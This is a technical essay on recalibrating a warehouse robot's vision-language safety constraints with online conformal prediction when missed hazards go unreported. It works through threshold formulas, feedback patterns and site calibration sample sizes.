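# Recalibrating a robot's uncertainty about safety constraints in deployment without ground-truth error labels

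## How a robot's hazard threshold is set, and which of its errors anyone sees

Robots that work among people need to avoid more than collisions. A laser scanner can detect a solid object two metres ahead, but it gets much the same reading from a ladder stored against a wall as from a ladder with a technician at the top. The robot needs to stay much farther from the second. Roboticists use the term semantic safety for the part of safety that depends on what things are and what people are doing with them. Several research groups now assign it to vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks trained on images and text together, which can describe a scene or rate how well a phrase fits it.

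VLMs make mistakes, and their confidence scores are a poor guide to how often. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that converts these scores into a decision rule with a controlled error rate. It needs a batch of cases with known correct answers to set the rule, and a continuing supply to keep the rule accurate if conditions change. A robot in deployment gets few such cases, and it gets the fewest of the most important kind, those in which it failed to recognise a hazard.

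### One judgement, from image to motion

In an invented warehouse, a robot carries cartons between racks and loading bays. It must follow constraints, which are rules that apply near something in view. One constraint is to keep one metre from a ladder in use. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) stores such a rule as a short record with fields for the type of constraint, the object, the buffer distance and the maximum driving and turning speeds. A person states the rule in ordinary language and a language model fills in the record, so the person must foresee every hazard.

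*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) dropped that requirement. Its system, CORE, gives a VLM the camera image and general guidelines, and the VLM proposes constraints for the scene. Each constraint pairs a class of object with a spatial relation, as in "around the wet-floor sign". A segmentation model finds the object's pixels, and depth measurements place them on a floor grid with 20-centimetre cells. The result is a map of where the robot may go.

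In the last step, the safety filter changes or blocks, at runtime, any planned motion that would break an active constraint. CORE's filter uses a control barrier function, a mathematical condition on motion commands that keeps a robot already inside the permitted region from leaving it. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's command. One of Feng and colleagues' filters is cruder. It leaves the planner's command unchanged while the predicted safety margin is adequate and otherwise switches to a backup manoeuvre. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence of steps for robot manipulation, where the danger can come from putting two particular objects in the wrong position relative to each other.

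A filter can enforce only the constraints it receives. Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in simulation in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, with 30 runs in which the planner steered the robot towards a violation. CORE succeeded in 93.3% of the runs, while a filter that used only geometry prevented none of the violations. None of CORE's failures came from the filtering step. In some, the VLM did not name the constraint when it mattered and identified it correctly in later frames, too late to help. In a separate test on 100 images, the best of five VLMs predicted unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time, and a smaller version of the same model did so 67% of the time. The errors may include wrongly chosen spatial relations as well as missed hazards. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies that act on images and language, found a similar problem when a VLM was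 added as a safety layer, because the layer had the VLM's blind spots.

### The score and the threshold

CORE uses the VLM's answer largely as given and lists the lack of per-frame uncertainty as a limitation. The conformal alternative keeps every label that fits the image well enough, rather than only the best one.

Whether a label fits "tolerably" is decided by its nonconformity score, which measures how badly the label fits what the camera shows. One simple choice of score is one minus the probability that the VLM assigns to the label. Suppose a rack half hides the technician on the ladder, and the VLM gives 0.30 to "in use" and 0.70 to "stored". The scores are then 0.70 for "in use" and 0.30 for "stored". The prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.80 the set contains both labels, but at 0.60 it contains only "stored", and the robot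 has no minimum distance to keep from the ladder.

When a prediction set contains several labels for an obstacle, the cautious choice is to follow the one with the strictest requirement. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a home robot keep the largest clearance that any label in the set requires. A moving person needs a large clearance, a slippery bathtub a moderate one, and a sofa only enough to avoid a collision. In trials on a four-legged robot, the most likely label was correct for 58.06% of obstacles, while the prediction sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time, against a target of 90%.

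Raising the threshold makes more constraints active, so the robot misses fewer hazards but gets less done. In the simulated homes, a variant that gave all obstacles a uniform margin broke semantic safety rules in 8.9% of episodes and reached all its goals in 8.7%, compared with 9.8% and 13.8% for CoSMO. The threshold should therefore be only about as high as the tolerated error rate requires.

Split conformal prediction finds that value in a few steps, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in general form. Choose a tolerated error rate, alpha. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in training the model and for which somebody has established the true label. Compute the score of the true label in each, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the k-th smallest, where

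k = (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up to a whole number.

For alpha = 5% and n = 100, the product (n + 1)(1 − alpha) is 95.95, which rounds up to k = 96. If the 96th smallest score is 0.80, the threshold is 0.80. With fewer than 19 cases, k exceeds n, so no finite threshold qualifies and every label has to stay in the set.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and new cases would not change their joint distribution. If this holds and there are no ties, the next case's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions relative to the 100 calibration scores. In 96 of those positions, the score does not exceed the threshold, so the prediction set contains the true label with probability 96/101, just over 95%. This probability is called the coverage.

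The coverage guarantee holds even if the VLM is inaccurate. An inaccurate VLM produces high scores for true labels, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger. Roboticists have also relied on this property to calibrate quantities other than labels. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the same quantile to determine when a robot arm should abandon its plan because it is likely to spill a bottle. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) calibrate errors in the predicted positions of objects that are about to fall or slide. They report that 99.3% of episodes in simulation were safe, compared with 43.3% for a filter that used only current geometry.

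The assumption is hard to meet, though. For example, cases from a summer warehouse with daylight at the doors are not interchangeable with cases from a December night shift. The 95% is also an average over all cases, so it is not guaranteed for a specific kind, such as ladders behind racks.

### Moving the threshold during deployment

Conditions drift, and the robot contributes to the drift: as Wang and colleagues point out, its safety rules alter where it goes and so what its camera records. An online conformal update responds by moving the threshold after each labelled case. The simplest version is quantile tracking, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, analyse as a kind of feedback controller:

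q(t+1) = q(t) + gamma × (err(t) − alpha)

Here q(t) is the threshold at step t, gamma is a fixed step size, and err(t) equals 1 if the true label fell outside the prediction set and 0 if it fell inside. With alpha = 0.05 and gamma = 0.05, an error raises the threshold by 0.0475 and a success lowers it by 0.0025. Nineteen successes cancel one error, so the threshold stays level on average when one case in twenty is an error.

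The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Each step's end point is the next step's starting point, so everything in between cancels (mathematicians call this a telescoping sum), which leaves

q(T+1) − q(1) = gamma × [sum of (err(t) − alpha) over T steps].

The left-hand side is bounded. If scores lie between 0 and B and the threshold climbs above B, every label enters the set, so errors become impossible and the threshold has to come down. If it falls below 0, the reverse happens. The total movement is therefore at most B + gamma, and dividing by gamma × T shows that the average error rate differs from alpha by at most (B + gamma)/(gamma × T). With B = 1 and the step size above, the bound is 21 percentage points after 100 labelled cases, which rules out very little, and 0.7 points after 3,000. The derivation doesn't use probability or assume exchangeability, so the bound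 holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary picked.

Quantile tracking has an older relative in Adaptive Conformal Inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced. Their rule leaves the threshold to a quantile of earlier scores and adjusts the error level at which to read off that quantile:

alpha(t+1) = alpha(t) + gamma × (alpha − err(t))

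An error lowers alpha(t), which selects a higher quantile and so raises the threshold. The same telescoping argument gives a similar bound. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments and a starting level of 5%, this worst-case bound takes about 19,100 labelled cases to shrink to one percentage point. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani show that the method is a special case of quantile tracking on a transformed score, with the drawback that alpha(t) can fall below 0, producing prediction sets that contain everything, or rise above 1, producing sets that contain nothing.

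Gibbs and Candès tested their rule on daily stock volatility with a target coverage of 90%. With a fixed error level, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below the target in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule kept it near the target. They plot four of the twelve stocks they examined, all ones on which the fixed version visibly failed, but they report that the adaptive rule did well on all twelve.

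A guarantee on the long-run average error rate is weak for a robot that shares a floor with people, because a day of nothing but errors followed by nineteen days without any would satisfy it. Theory supports this concern, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that for independent, identically distributed data, a constant step size makes the chance of coverage swing towards 0 and back towards 1 infinitely often. Step sizes that shrink over time can settle the threshold if the scoring model also settles, but the threshold reacts more slowly later on.

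All these rules also need err(t). In stock market forecasting, the day's volatility becomes public after trading ends, so err(t) is available whether the forecast was good or bad. For the robot, somebody has to establish whether there was a technician on the ladder, after successes as well as errors, because the downward steps depend on err(t) = 0 and the upward steps on err(t) = 1. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) adapt the update to missing labels in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, and point out that err(t) has a value at every step even when nobody can observe it. Wang and colleagues obtain labels from a larger model that answers after a delay.

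### Coverage over real hazards

The warehouse robot makes 10,000 judgements a day, each about one object and one possible constraint. The hazard is real in 100 of them. The operator wants the robot to miss at most 5% of real hazards, which is five a day on average. A miss is a real hazard whose constraint was not active.

Suppose the robot never activates a constraint. Its prediction set is always "no hazard", which is correct 9,900 times out of 10,000. Coverage over all judgements is 99%, above a 95% target, but the miss rate, the share of real hazards that the robot misses, is 100%. An operator who calibrated on a random sample of all judgements would tolerate 500 errors a day, five times the number of hazards in the building. Running the online update over all judgements would offer no protection, and would at first lower the threshold further, because the 1% error rate is below the 5%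 target.

The remedy is to count only real hazards. This applies what Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call label-conditional coverage, which groups the calibration cases by true label and computes a separate threshold for each group. The 100 calibration cases behind the ladder threshold must then all be real hazards, and the steps of the online update must also count real hazards. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) requires that, when a planned trajectory is unsafe, the prediction set omit the label "unsafe" with probability at most alpha. Each omission is a miss, so coverage over hazards is one minus the miss rate. False alarms are minimised subject to that limit on misses.

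Counting this way requires many more labels. A random sample would need about 10,000 judgements, a full day's worth, to contain 100 hazards. Loading bays and aisle crossings account for 90 of those hazards but only 500 of the daily judgements, so nearly one judgement in five there involves a real hazard. The other 9,500 judgements contain 10 hazards, about one in 950. An overall miss rate can hide poor performance in this second group. A robot that caught every hazard at the bays and crossings but missed five of the ten elsewhere would still meet the 5% target.

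### Who notices an error

A spurious constraint, one that is active when there is no real hazard, interrupts work. The robot stops in front of a stored ladder or takes a longer route, cartons arrive late, and someone goes to check. In Ravichandran and colleagues' trials on a physical robot, the VLM once proposed an overly conservative constraint, and the robot did not cross safe ground. This error was noticeable without a careful review of the recordings because the robot did not finish its task.

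To someone a few metres away, a miss looks like a correct decision to carry on. The robot passes thirty centimetres from the ladder, the technician keeps his balance, and the log records another delivery. Some misses end in contact or a shout, but generally only when something else also goes wrong. Researchers can count misses in an experiment because they placed the hazards themselves. In the warehouse, a robot that exactly meets its target makes five misses a day, scattered among as many as 9,900 passes where there was nothing to avoid.

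| Real hazard? | Constraint active? | What happens | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Caught hazard: the robot keeps its distance | People nearby, perhaps; they have little reason to record it |
| Yes | No | Miss: the robot drives on as planned | Usually nobody, unless contact or a close call follows |
| No | Yes | Spurious constraint: the robot stops, slows or detours for nothing | The operator, and whoever is waiting for the cartons |
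| No | No | Correct pass: the robot drives on as planned | Nobody, and nobody needs to |

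## What missing feedback does to the threshold

The warehouse robot gets no feedback on most of its misses, so the programmer has to decide how the online update treats cases without feedback. The update can count them as successes, or it can ignore them and use only labelled cases. Either choice can leave a permanent error in the miss rate, and simple algebra is enough to calculate its size.

### Entering silence as "correct"

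Let r be the reporting probability, the chance that a miss, once it has happened, produces any feedback. Suppose r = 0.2, so that people complain about one miss in five. If the true miss rate is m, a share m × r of the hazards produce a reported miss, and the update treats all the others as successes. Its average movement per hazard is

gamma × (m × r − alpha).

The threshold stops drifting when this is zero, which happens at

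m = alpha / r.

With a target miss rate of alpha = 5% and a reporting rate of r = 0.2, the actual miss rate settles at 25%. The robot misses 25 of its 100 hazards a day, but people report only five of them, so the logged miss rate is 5%. An operator who compares the log with the target will find nothing wrong because the two rates match.

The threshold can drift quickly. With a step size of 0.05 and a true miss rate that starts on target, it moves by an average of 0.05 × (0.01 − 0.05) = −0.002 per hazard. At that rate, it would fall from 0.80 to 0.60 within a day, low enough for the robot to treat the half-hidden ladder as stored. The fall slows as misses become more frequent, because reports of them do too.

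*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) analyses the general case, where any report about a past prediction may be wrong. It bounds the gap between the actual error rate and alpha by the sum of three terms. The first is the usual (B + gamma)/(gamma × T), which shrinks over time. The second is the difference between the number of false "correct" reports and the number of false "error" reports, as a share of all cases. The third accounts for how much further wrong reports can move the threshold. In the warehouse, unreported misses make up 20% of hazards, with no false alarms to offset them, so the second term is 20 percentage points and the third adds one. The bound therefore allows a long-run gap of 21 points, and the actual gap is 20.

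Their experiments on an image classification task with a 90% coverage target show the opposite effect. They flipped "correct" and "error" reports with the same probability, and coverage rose above the target while the prediction sets grew. When nine reports in ten should be "correct", random flips create many more false errors than false successes. If 5% of reports are flipped, for example, the true error rate settles at (10% − 5%)/(1 − 2 × 5%), or 5.6%. Random flips would therefore make a robot too cautious, whereas unreported misses make it less cautious.

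Wang, Zecchin and Simeone propose two fixes. The simpler one ignores the reports whenever the threshold is outside the range of possible scores, because the right answer is then known without them. Inside the range it still relies on the reports, so the 25% remains. The other fix estimates how often reports are wrong by pushing the threshold to its extremes on selected rounds. At the bottom extreme the prediction set is empty, so a "correct" report must be false. On a robot, this would mean driving past people on ladders with the constraints switched off in order to test the reports. No operator could defend doing this, even though such rounds make up only about a share alpha of the test rounds and so do not break the long-run guarantee.

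The formula alpha/r assumes, among other idealisations, that the threshold stays inside its range. This fails if r is below alpha, because even a robot that misses every hazard then generates too few reports to keep the threshold from falling to the bottom.

It also treats r as constant. Suppose people report a fifth of the misses at the loading bays and aisle crossings, where 90 of the day's hazards occur, and none elsewhere. The threshold settles where those 90 hazards produce five reports a day, which corresponds to a local miss rate of 27.8%. Misses in the other aisles do not affect the threshold.

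The third idealisation is that the update takes exactly one step per real hazard, which requires somebody to count the hazards. A robot that drives past a technician without recognising the danger cannot count that hazard. If it took a downward step after every silent judgement, it would need about 500 reports a day to balance 10,000 judgements. With 100 hazards a day and r = 0.2, it can expect at most 20 reports.

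### Skipping the silent cases

A more careful programmer would leave the threshold alone unless somebody supplies a label. The result then also depends on s, the chance that somebody confirms a hazard that the robot caught. Among all hazards, a share m × r are labelled misses and a share (1 − m) × s are labelled catches. The update brings the share of misses among labelled cases to alpha:

m × r / (m × r + (1 − m) × s) = alpha.

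This is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of a miss divided by the chance of a catch:

m/(1 − m) = (s/r) × alpha/(1 − alpha).

A 5% target corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. If s = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the true odds are 2.5 times as high, so the miss rate is about 11.6%. This is less than half the 25% from the first method but more than twice the target.

The bias can also go the other way. People get little reward for confirming that a robot behaved properly, so s may well be lower than r. With s = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the odds of a miss fall to a quarter of the target odds, and the miss rate settles at 1.3%. The robot then has more spurious constraints than the target requires, so the cartons arrive late. If nobody confirms any catches, every label is a miss, and the threshold climbs until every constraint is active.

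| Treatment of silence | r | s | Long-run miss rate | Misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No silence: every hazard labelled | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5 |
| Entered as "correct" | 0.5 | no effect | 10% | 10 |
| Entered as "correct" | 0.2 | no effect | 25% | 25 |
| Skipped | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11.6% | about 12 |
| Skipped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5% | 5 |
| Skipped | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.3% | about 1 |

In every row, the miss rate that the operator calculates from the update's own records is 5%.

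Skipping gives the right answer when s equals r. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) analyses the same kind of rule, which adjusts the error level only in rounds that reveal a label. Its basic guarantee covers those rounds. To extend the guarantee to the other rounds, the paper assumes that labels are missing completely at random, meaning that whether a case gets a label does not depend on the case. Complaints and compliments in a warehouse are unlikely to meet that condition.

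### Kinds of feedback, from rich to poor

Researchers have studied several patterns of missing feedback, and a method designed for one can fail badly under another. The ranking below depends more on how hard the gaps are to repair than on the number of labels. A random 2% sample may contain far fewer labels than a stream of semi-bandit feedback, but its gaps are easier to repair because they are unrelated to the robot's errors.

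| Feedback | What the learner finds out | Warehouse equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The true label after every case | A supervisor watches every pass |
| Delayed | The same, some time later | A reviewer works through all of yesterday's recordings |
| Intermittent at random | The true label in randomly chosen cases | A reviewer checks a random sample |
| Semi-bandit | The true label if it was in the prediction set, otherwise only that it was not | Somebody objects to every miss without saying what the hazard was |
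| One-sided | The true label only if the constraint was active | Somebody checks each time the robot keeps its distance, and never when it drives on |
| None | Nothing about any decision that the robot acted on | The robot learns only from cases that it hands to a person |

Delayed labels are manageable, although the update relies on older information and performs worse as the delay grows. Labels missing at random are also manageable, because the update can weight each label it receives according to the probability of obtaining it. Missing feedback is harder to handle when the robot's own decisions affect which labels it receives.

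The term "bandit feedback" comes from slot machines, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine just played. *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2024) studies a strict version in which the learner guesses one label and finds out only whether the guess was right. The method weights each correct guess by the inverse of the probability of making it, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true label. However, even this learner gets feedback after every guess.

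### When every miss is known

*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) uses document search as its main example. The system returns a set of documents, and the user either picks the right one or reports that it is missing. The paper assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is a fresh draw from the same unchanging source.

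In terms of nonconformity scores, the algorithm starts with a threshold high enough to include every label in the set, and only lowers it from there. After each case, it estimates the distribution of true-label scores and adds a safety margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. When the set misses the true label, the algorithm can't compute that label's score, so it records the current threshold instead. This works because the calculation depends only on how many scores lie beyond the threshold, not on their exact values.

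With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold never drops below the value that unlimited calibration data would give over T cases. This is much stronger than a guarantee about the long-run average, but the margin is large at first. With T = 10,000 and a 5% target, the margin stays above 5% for nearly 3,700 cases, so the warehouse robot would keep every constraint active for its first 37 days.

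Ge and colleagues also explain that a method that ignores its misses collects only low scores, so its threshold falls and the next misses exclude even more of the high scores. They tested this on image classification, document search and simulated auctions, with a 90% coverage target and 10,000 cases each. One comparison method, Adaptive Conformal Inference, could adjust its error level after every miss but could record a score only after a success. Their own algorithm reached the target in all three tasks, while Adaptive Conformal Inference reached it in none.

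*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the i.i.d. assumption and allows an adversary to choose each case after seeing the learner's past actions. It treats choosing a threshold from a grid of candidates as a bandit problem. A modified version of EXP3.P, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps a running score for each candidate and picks one at random, favoring those that have done well but leaving every candidate some chance of selection.

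The modified algorithm gets more information from each result. After a success, the true label is known, so the algorithm can work out how every other candidate threshold would have done. After a miss, it can infer only that all lower thresholds would also have missed, and it assumes that the higher ones would have succeeded.

The permitted excess over the target miss rate shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of (K ln K)/T, where K is the number of candidates. In Yang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, with K = 200 and T = 50,000, this quantity is 0.146 before constants, about as large as the 15% target. They suspect that their bound is looser than necessary, and the results were much better than it guarantees. When the scoring function changed over time, their method's miss rate approached the target, while that of Ge and colleagues' algorithm kept falling. On an aerodynamics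 dataset whose inputs shifted partway through, Yang and colleagues' method was cautious, producing larger prediction sets than a method that saw every label.

Both algorithms receive feedback on every miss. That is reasonable in document search, because the user wanted the document and knows it isn't there. But the technician on the ladder may never have noticed the robot, so the robot may get no feedback about a miss.

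### Feedback on one side only

Computer scientists use the term "apple tasting" for problems in which one of the two possible decisions produces no feedback. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, describe a learner that accepts or rejects each item and finds out the right answer only if it accepted, just as a taster learns nothing about the apples thrown away. In the warehouse, activating a constraint corresponds to accepting.

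The proven results are fairly encouraging, because one-sided feedback can increase the number of mistakes but doesn't make learning impossible. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a class of decision rules learnable if the learner's expected excess of mistakes over the best rule in the class grows more slowly than the number of cases T. If some rule in the class is always right, the expected number of mistakes under one-sided feedback either stays constant, grows like the square root of T, or grows in proportion to T. With full feedback, the middle category doesn't exist.

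*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that every class learnable with full feedback in the easiest standard setting remains learnable with one-sided feedback, even by a learner that never randomises. But if even the best rule makes some mistakes, a deterministic learner can make many more mistakes than a randomised one. For the harder classes, if the best rule makes k mistakes over T cases, a randomised learner makes around k + √T and a deterministic one around √(k × T), leaving out constants and logarithms. With T = 10,000 and k = 100, that is 200 mistakes against 1,000. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it takes the cases, which a robot meeting ladders in an aisle can't do.

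Learning under one-sided feedback requires accepting some items that look bad. For the robot, this means sometimes keeping its distance from a ladder it believes is stored, and having somebody check whether it is. The robot has to take a detour, but this is a far more acceptable experiment than driving past people with the constraints off.

The theorems don't solve the robot's problem. They count all mistakes together, so a learner can meet the bound even if most of its mistakes are dangerous. They also assume that accepting always reveals the truth, but when a robot in the warehouse correctly avoids a technician, there is usually no record that it was right.

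### No feedback on decisions at all

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner never finds out whether any of its predictions was right. In each round it either issues a prediction set or asks for the true label, but not both. A robot using this method would occasionally stop and hand the judgement to a person. The algorithm requests labels at random with a known probability and uses them to estimate how every candidate threshold would have performed, including those it used in rounds when it didn't ask for a label.

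For T rounds, the algorithm asks for a label in a share T^(−1/3) of them. With M candidate thresholds, its expected coverage falls short of a chosen level by at most

(2 × √(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

For 32 candidates, this is 22 percentage points after 10,000 rounds, with 4.6% of the rounds labeled, and 4.7 points after a million rounds. The warehouse robot meets 10,000 real hazards in 100 days and a million in about 27 years. Even this is optimistic, because a random label request usually falls on a case with no hazard. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing more cleverly when to request labels cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

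Here too, the method performed better in practice than its bound suggested. One experiment used it as a safety monitor that sorted prompts to a language model into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. It received labels for about 5% of prompts. Adaptive Conformal Inference, which received labels for all of them, produced only slightly smaller prediction sets at similar coverage.

### What a few labels can establish

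All of these methods rely on some assumption about how labels arise. Without one, very little follows from a partial set of labels. Suppose that people label 2% of real hazards and that 10% of the labelled ones are misses. The overall miss rate is a weighted average:

miss rate = 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × (miss rate among unlabelled hazards).

Over 50 days the robot meets 5,000 hazards. Only 100 of them have labels, and 10 of those are known misses. The miss rate among the other 4,900 could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the true number of misses is between 10 and 4,910, which puts the overall miss rate between 0.2% and 98.2%.

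*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces this argument to the economist Charles Manski, who applied it to surveys that some people had dropped out of. More months of data at the same labelling rate would not narrow the interval, because its width comes from missing labels rather than sampling error. To prove without assumptions that the robot meets its 5% target for missed hazards, the operator would need labels for at least 95% of hazards, and at exactly 95%, none of the labelled hazards could be a miss.

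The robot's position resembles the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of bail: if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended. Jailing is the cautious decision, but the robot doesn't learn the outcome when it makes the incautious one, so the missing cases are exactly those where a technician may have been in danger.

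The most common remedy is to assume that labels are missing at random, a weaker assumption than missing completely at random. Labelling may depend on recorded features, such as the aisle and the time of day, but among cases with the same features it must be independent of the true outcome. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that this assumption replaces an interval with a single value, provided that every kind of case has a real chance of being labelled. For conformal prediction, Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024), in *Simultaneous Conformal Prediction of Missing Outcomes with Propensity Score ε-Discretization*, group cases by their chance of being labelled, called the propensity. Their coverage guarantee for the unlabelled cases is exact when the propensity is known and approximate when they estimate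 it.

Neither half of this assumption is reliable in the warehouse. Whether people report an event depends on whether it was a miss, and the camera may not record what made them notice. Some misses, such as those in an empty aisle on a night shift, have no chance of being labelled. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same objection about bail, where the law rules out release for some defendants. They suggest treating experts' decisions as true labels wherever the experts almost always agree. In a partly artificial dataset built from calls to a child welfare hotline, this corrected a model that had generalised badly to the cases that staff confidently screened out. With the real outcomes, it did not change overall performance.

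A warehouse operator might similarly record a ladder as stored if every forklift driver drives straight past it. The VLM's consistency can't replace ground-truth error labels, because a model that fails to detect half-hidden technicians every time is also consistent.

Differences between labellers can also help narrow the range of possible miss rates. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) derives bounds for settings where cases are assigned to decision-makers independently of the true outcome, and proves that these bounds cannot be tightened without further assumptions. Suppose one supervisor labels 2% of hazards and another labels 30%, both find that 10% of the hazards they label are misses, and the rota is unrelated to where the hazards are or how well the robot handles them. The first supervisor's labels alone allow a miss rate between 0.2% and 98.2%,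 and the second's allow 3% to 73%. Because the rota is unrelated to the hazards, the narrower range applies to both supervisors' shifts, but it is still too wide for setting a threshold.

An assumption about reporting habits narrows the range much further. By the odds formula, the true odds of a miss are s/r times the odds among labelled cases. If the operator is confident that people are at most twice as likely to report a miss as to confirm a catch, and at least half as likely, then a 10% miss rate among labelled hazards puts the true rate between 5.3% and 18.2%. That whole range is above the robot's 5% target, so the robot is failing to meet it. Evidence for the factor of two is hard to find, however, because measuring r requires knowing about misses that nobody reported.

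## Collecting and using a calibration set at the site

Complaints and compliments cover only what people notice. A site calibration set instead uses labeled cases that the operator picks without regard to how the robot handled them. The robot drives its real routes, people label a sample of its camera footage, and the threshold comes from the scores of the real hazards in that sample. The sample includes hazards that the robot missed and nobody reported, so the calculation doesn't depend on the reporting probability.

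### From test drives to a threshold

In the warehouse, commissioning could go like this:

1. Drive the real routes. The robot makes its normal deliveries on every shift, on days spread over several weeks. No tested threshold exists yet, so it keeps every constraint active or has an attendant beside it, although this caution slightly changes where it goes and what it sees. The log stores the images and the score of every candidate label, including labels that had no effect on the motion.
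2. Draw cases at random from the log. The operator must not start from the VLM's own hazard warnings, because that would leave out the hazards with the highest scores and make the threshold too low.
3. Have two people label each case separately, without seeing the VLM's answer. They can watch the whole recording, which often shows the technician clearly a few seconds after the robot had to decide.
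4. Keep only the real hazards and compute the threshold from their scores. With 100 hazards, it is the 96th smallest.
5. Write down the conditions: dates, shifts, lighting, rack layout, camera, VLM version, prompt and labelling rules.

If the operator later changes the VLM or the prompt, the old threshold is no longer valid, but the labels still are. The operator can rescore the stored images with the new model or prompt and compute a new threshold the same day. The set shouldn't include cases used for writing or tuning the prompt, because the model will do better on them than on new ones.

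Most of the labelling time goes to finding hazards. At ten seconds per judgement, one labeller needs about 28 hours to label a single day's judgements. Labelling only those from the loading bays and aisle crossings would take less than an hour and a half and cover all but ten of the hazards, but it would provide no evidence that the resulting threshold holds in the other aisles.

The operator can give each zone its own threshold, just as real hazards have theirs, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds within each zone. A zone with no cases gets an infinite threshold, so every constraint stays active there. In the aisles away from the bays and crossings, collecting even 19 hazards would take about 18,000 judgements, or 50 hours of labelling. For the first few months, leaving the constraints on in those aisles may be cheaper than labelling.

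### How many hazards are enough

A 5% target requires at least 19 independent hazards. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so a single unusual hazard, such as an oddly placed ladder, can determine the threshold the robot uses everywhere. The 95% coverage guarantee still holds, but it is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, so coverage with the one set they have may be higher or lower.

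Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how much coverage varies from one set to another. A threshold's coverage is the share of all future hazards that score at or below it. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so the calculation can treat them as numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The 96th smallest of 100 such numbers follows a Beta(96, 5) distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve between 0 and 1. Its mean is 96/101, or 95.0%, and its standard deviation is

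√(96 × 5 / (101² × 102)) = 2.1 percentage points.

For nine out of ten calibration sets, the true miss rate falls between 2.0% and 8.9%. An operator who does everything right may therefore have from two to nine misses a day.

| Independent hazards | Score used as threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th smallest | 95.0% | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
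| 59 | 57th smallest | 95.0% | 2.8 points | 5.7% |
| 100 | 96th smallest | 95.0% | 2.1 points | 2.4% |
| 400 | 381st smallest | 95.0% | 1.1 points | under 0.1% |

Even with 100 hazards, there is a 44% chance that the true miss rate is above the 5% target, though usually not by much. An operator can cut that chance to 3.7%, and the average miss rate to 2.0%, by using the 99th smallest score instead of the 96th, but this produces more spurious constraints.

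These figures need independent cases from one unchanging source. Exchangeability alone is enough for the average guarantee but not for the Beta distribution.

### Why 100 frames of one pallet are not 100 cases

Suppose a pallet hangs over the edge of a rack, and the camera records 100 frames of it as the robot drives past. The scores are nearly identical, so the 96th smallest is effectively the pallet's score. The next hazard will be a different one, as likely to score above the pallet as below it, so the expected coverage from these 100 frames is about 50%.

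Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, study this problem using the example of pupils sampled from several classrooms. They assume that whole groups could trade places, and that cases within a group could too, but not that all cases are interchangeable. Their method gives every group the same total weight. With K groups, each of the N cases in a group gets a weight of

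1/((K + 1) × N),

and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an imaginary case with an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 95%. The pallet's 100 frames together then count as much as a single frame of a ladder, and a case from a new group has at least a 95% chance of being covered. The infinite score must not take up more than 5% of the weight, so the operator needs at least 19 different hazards, however many frames there are of each.

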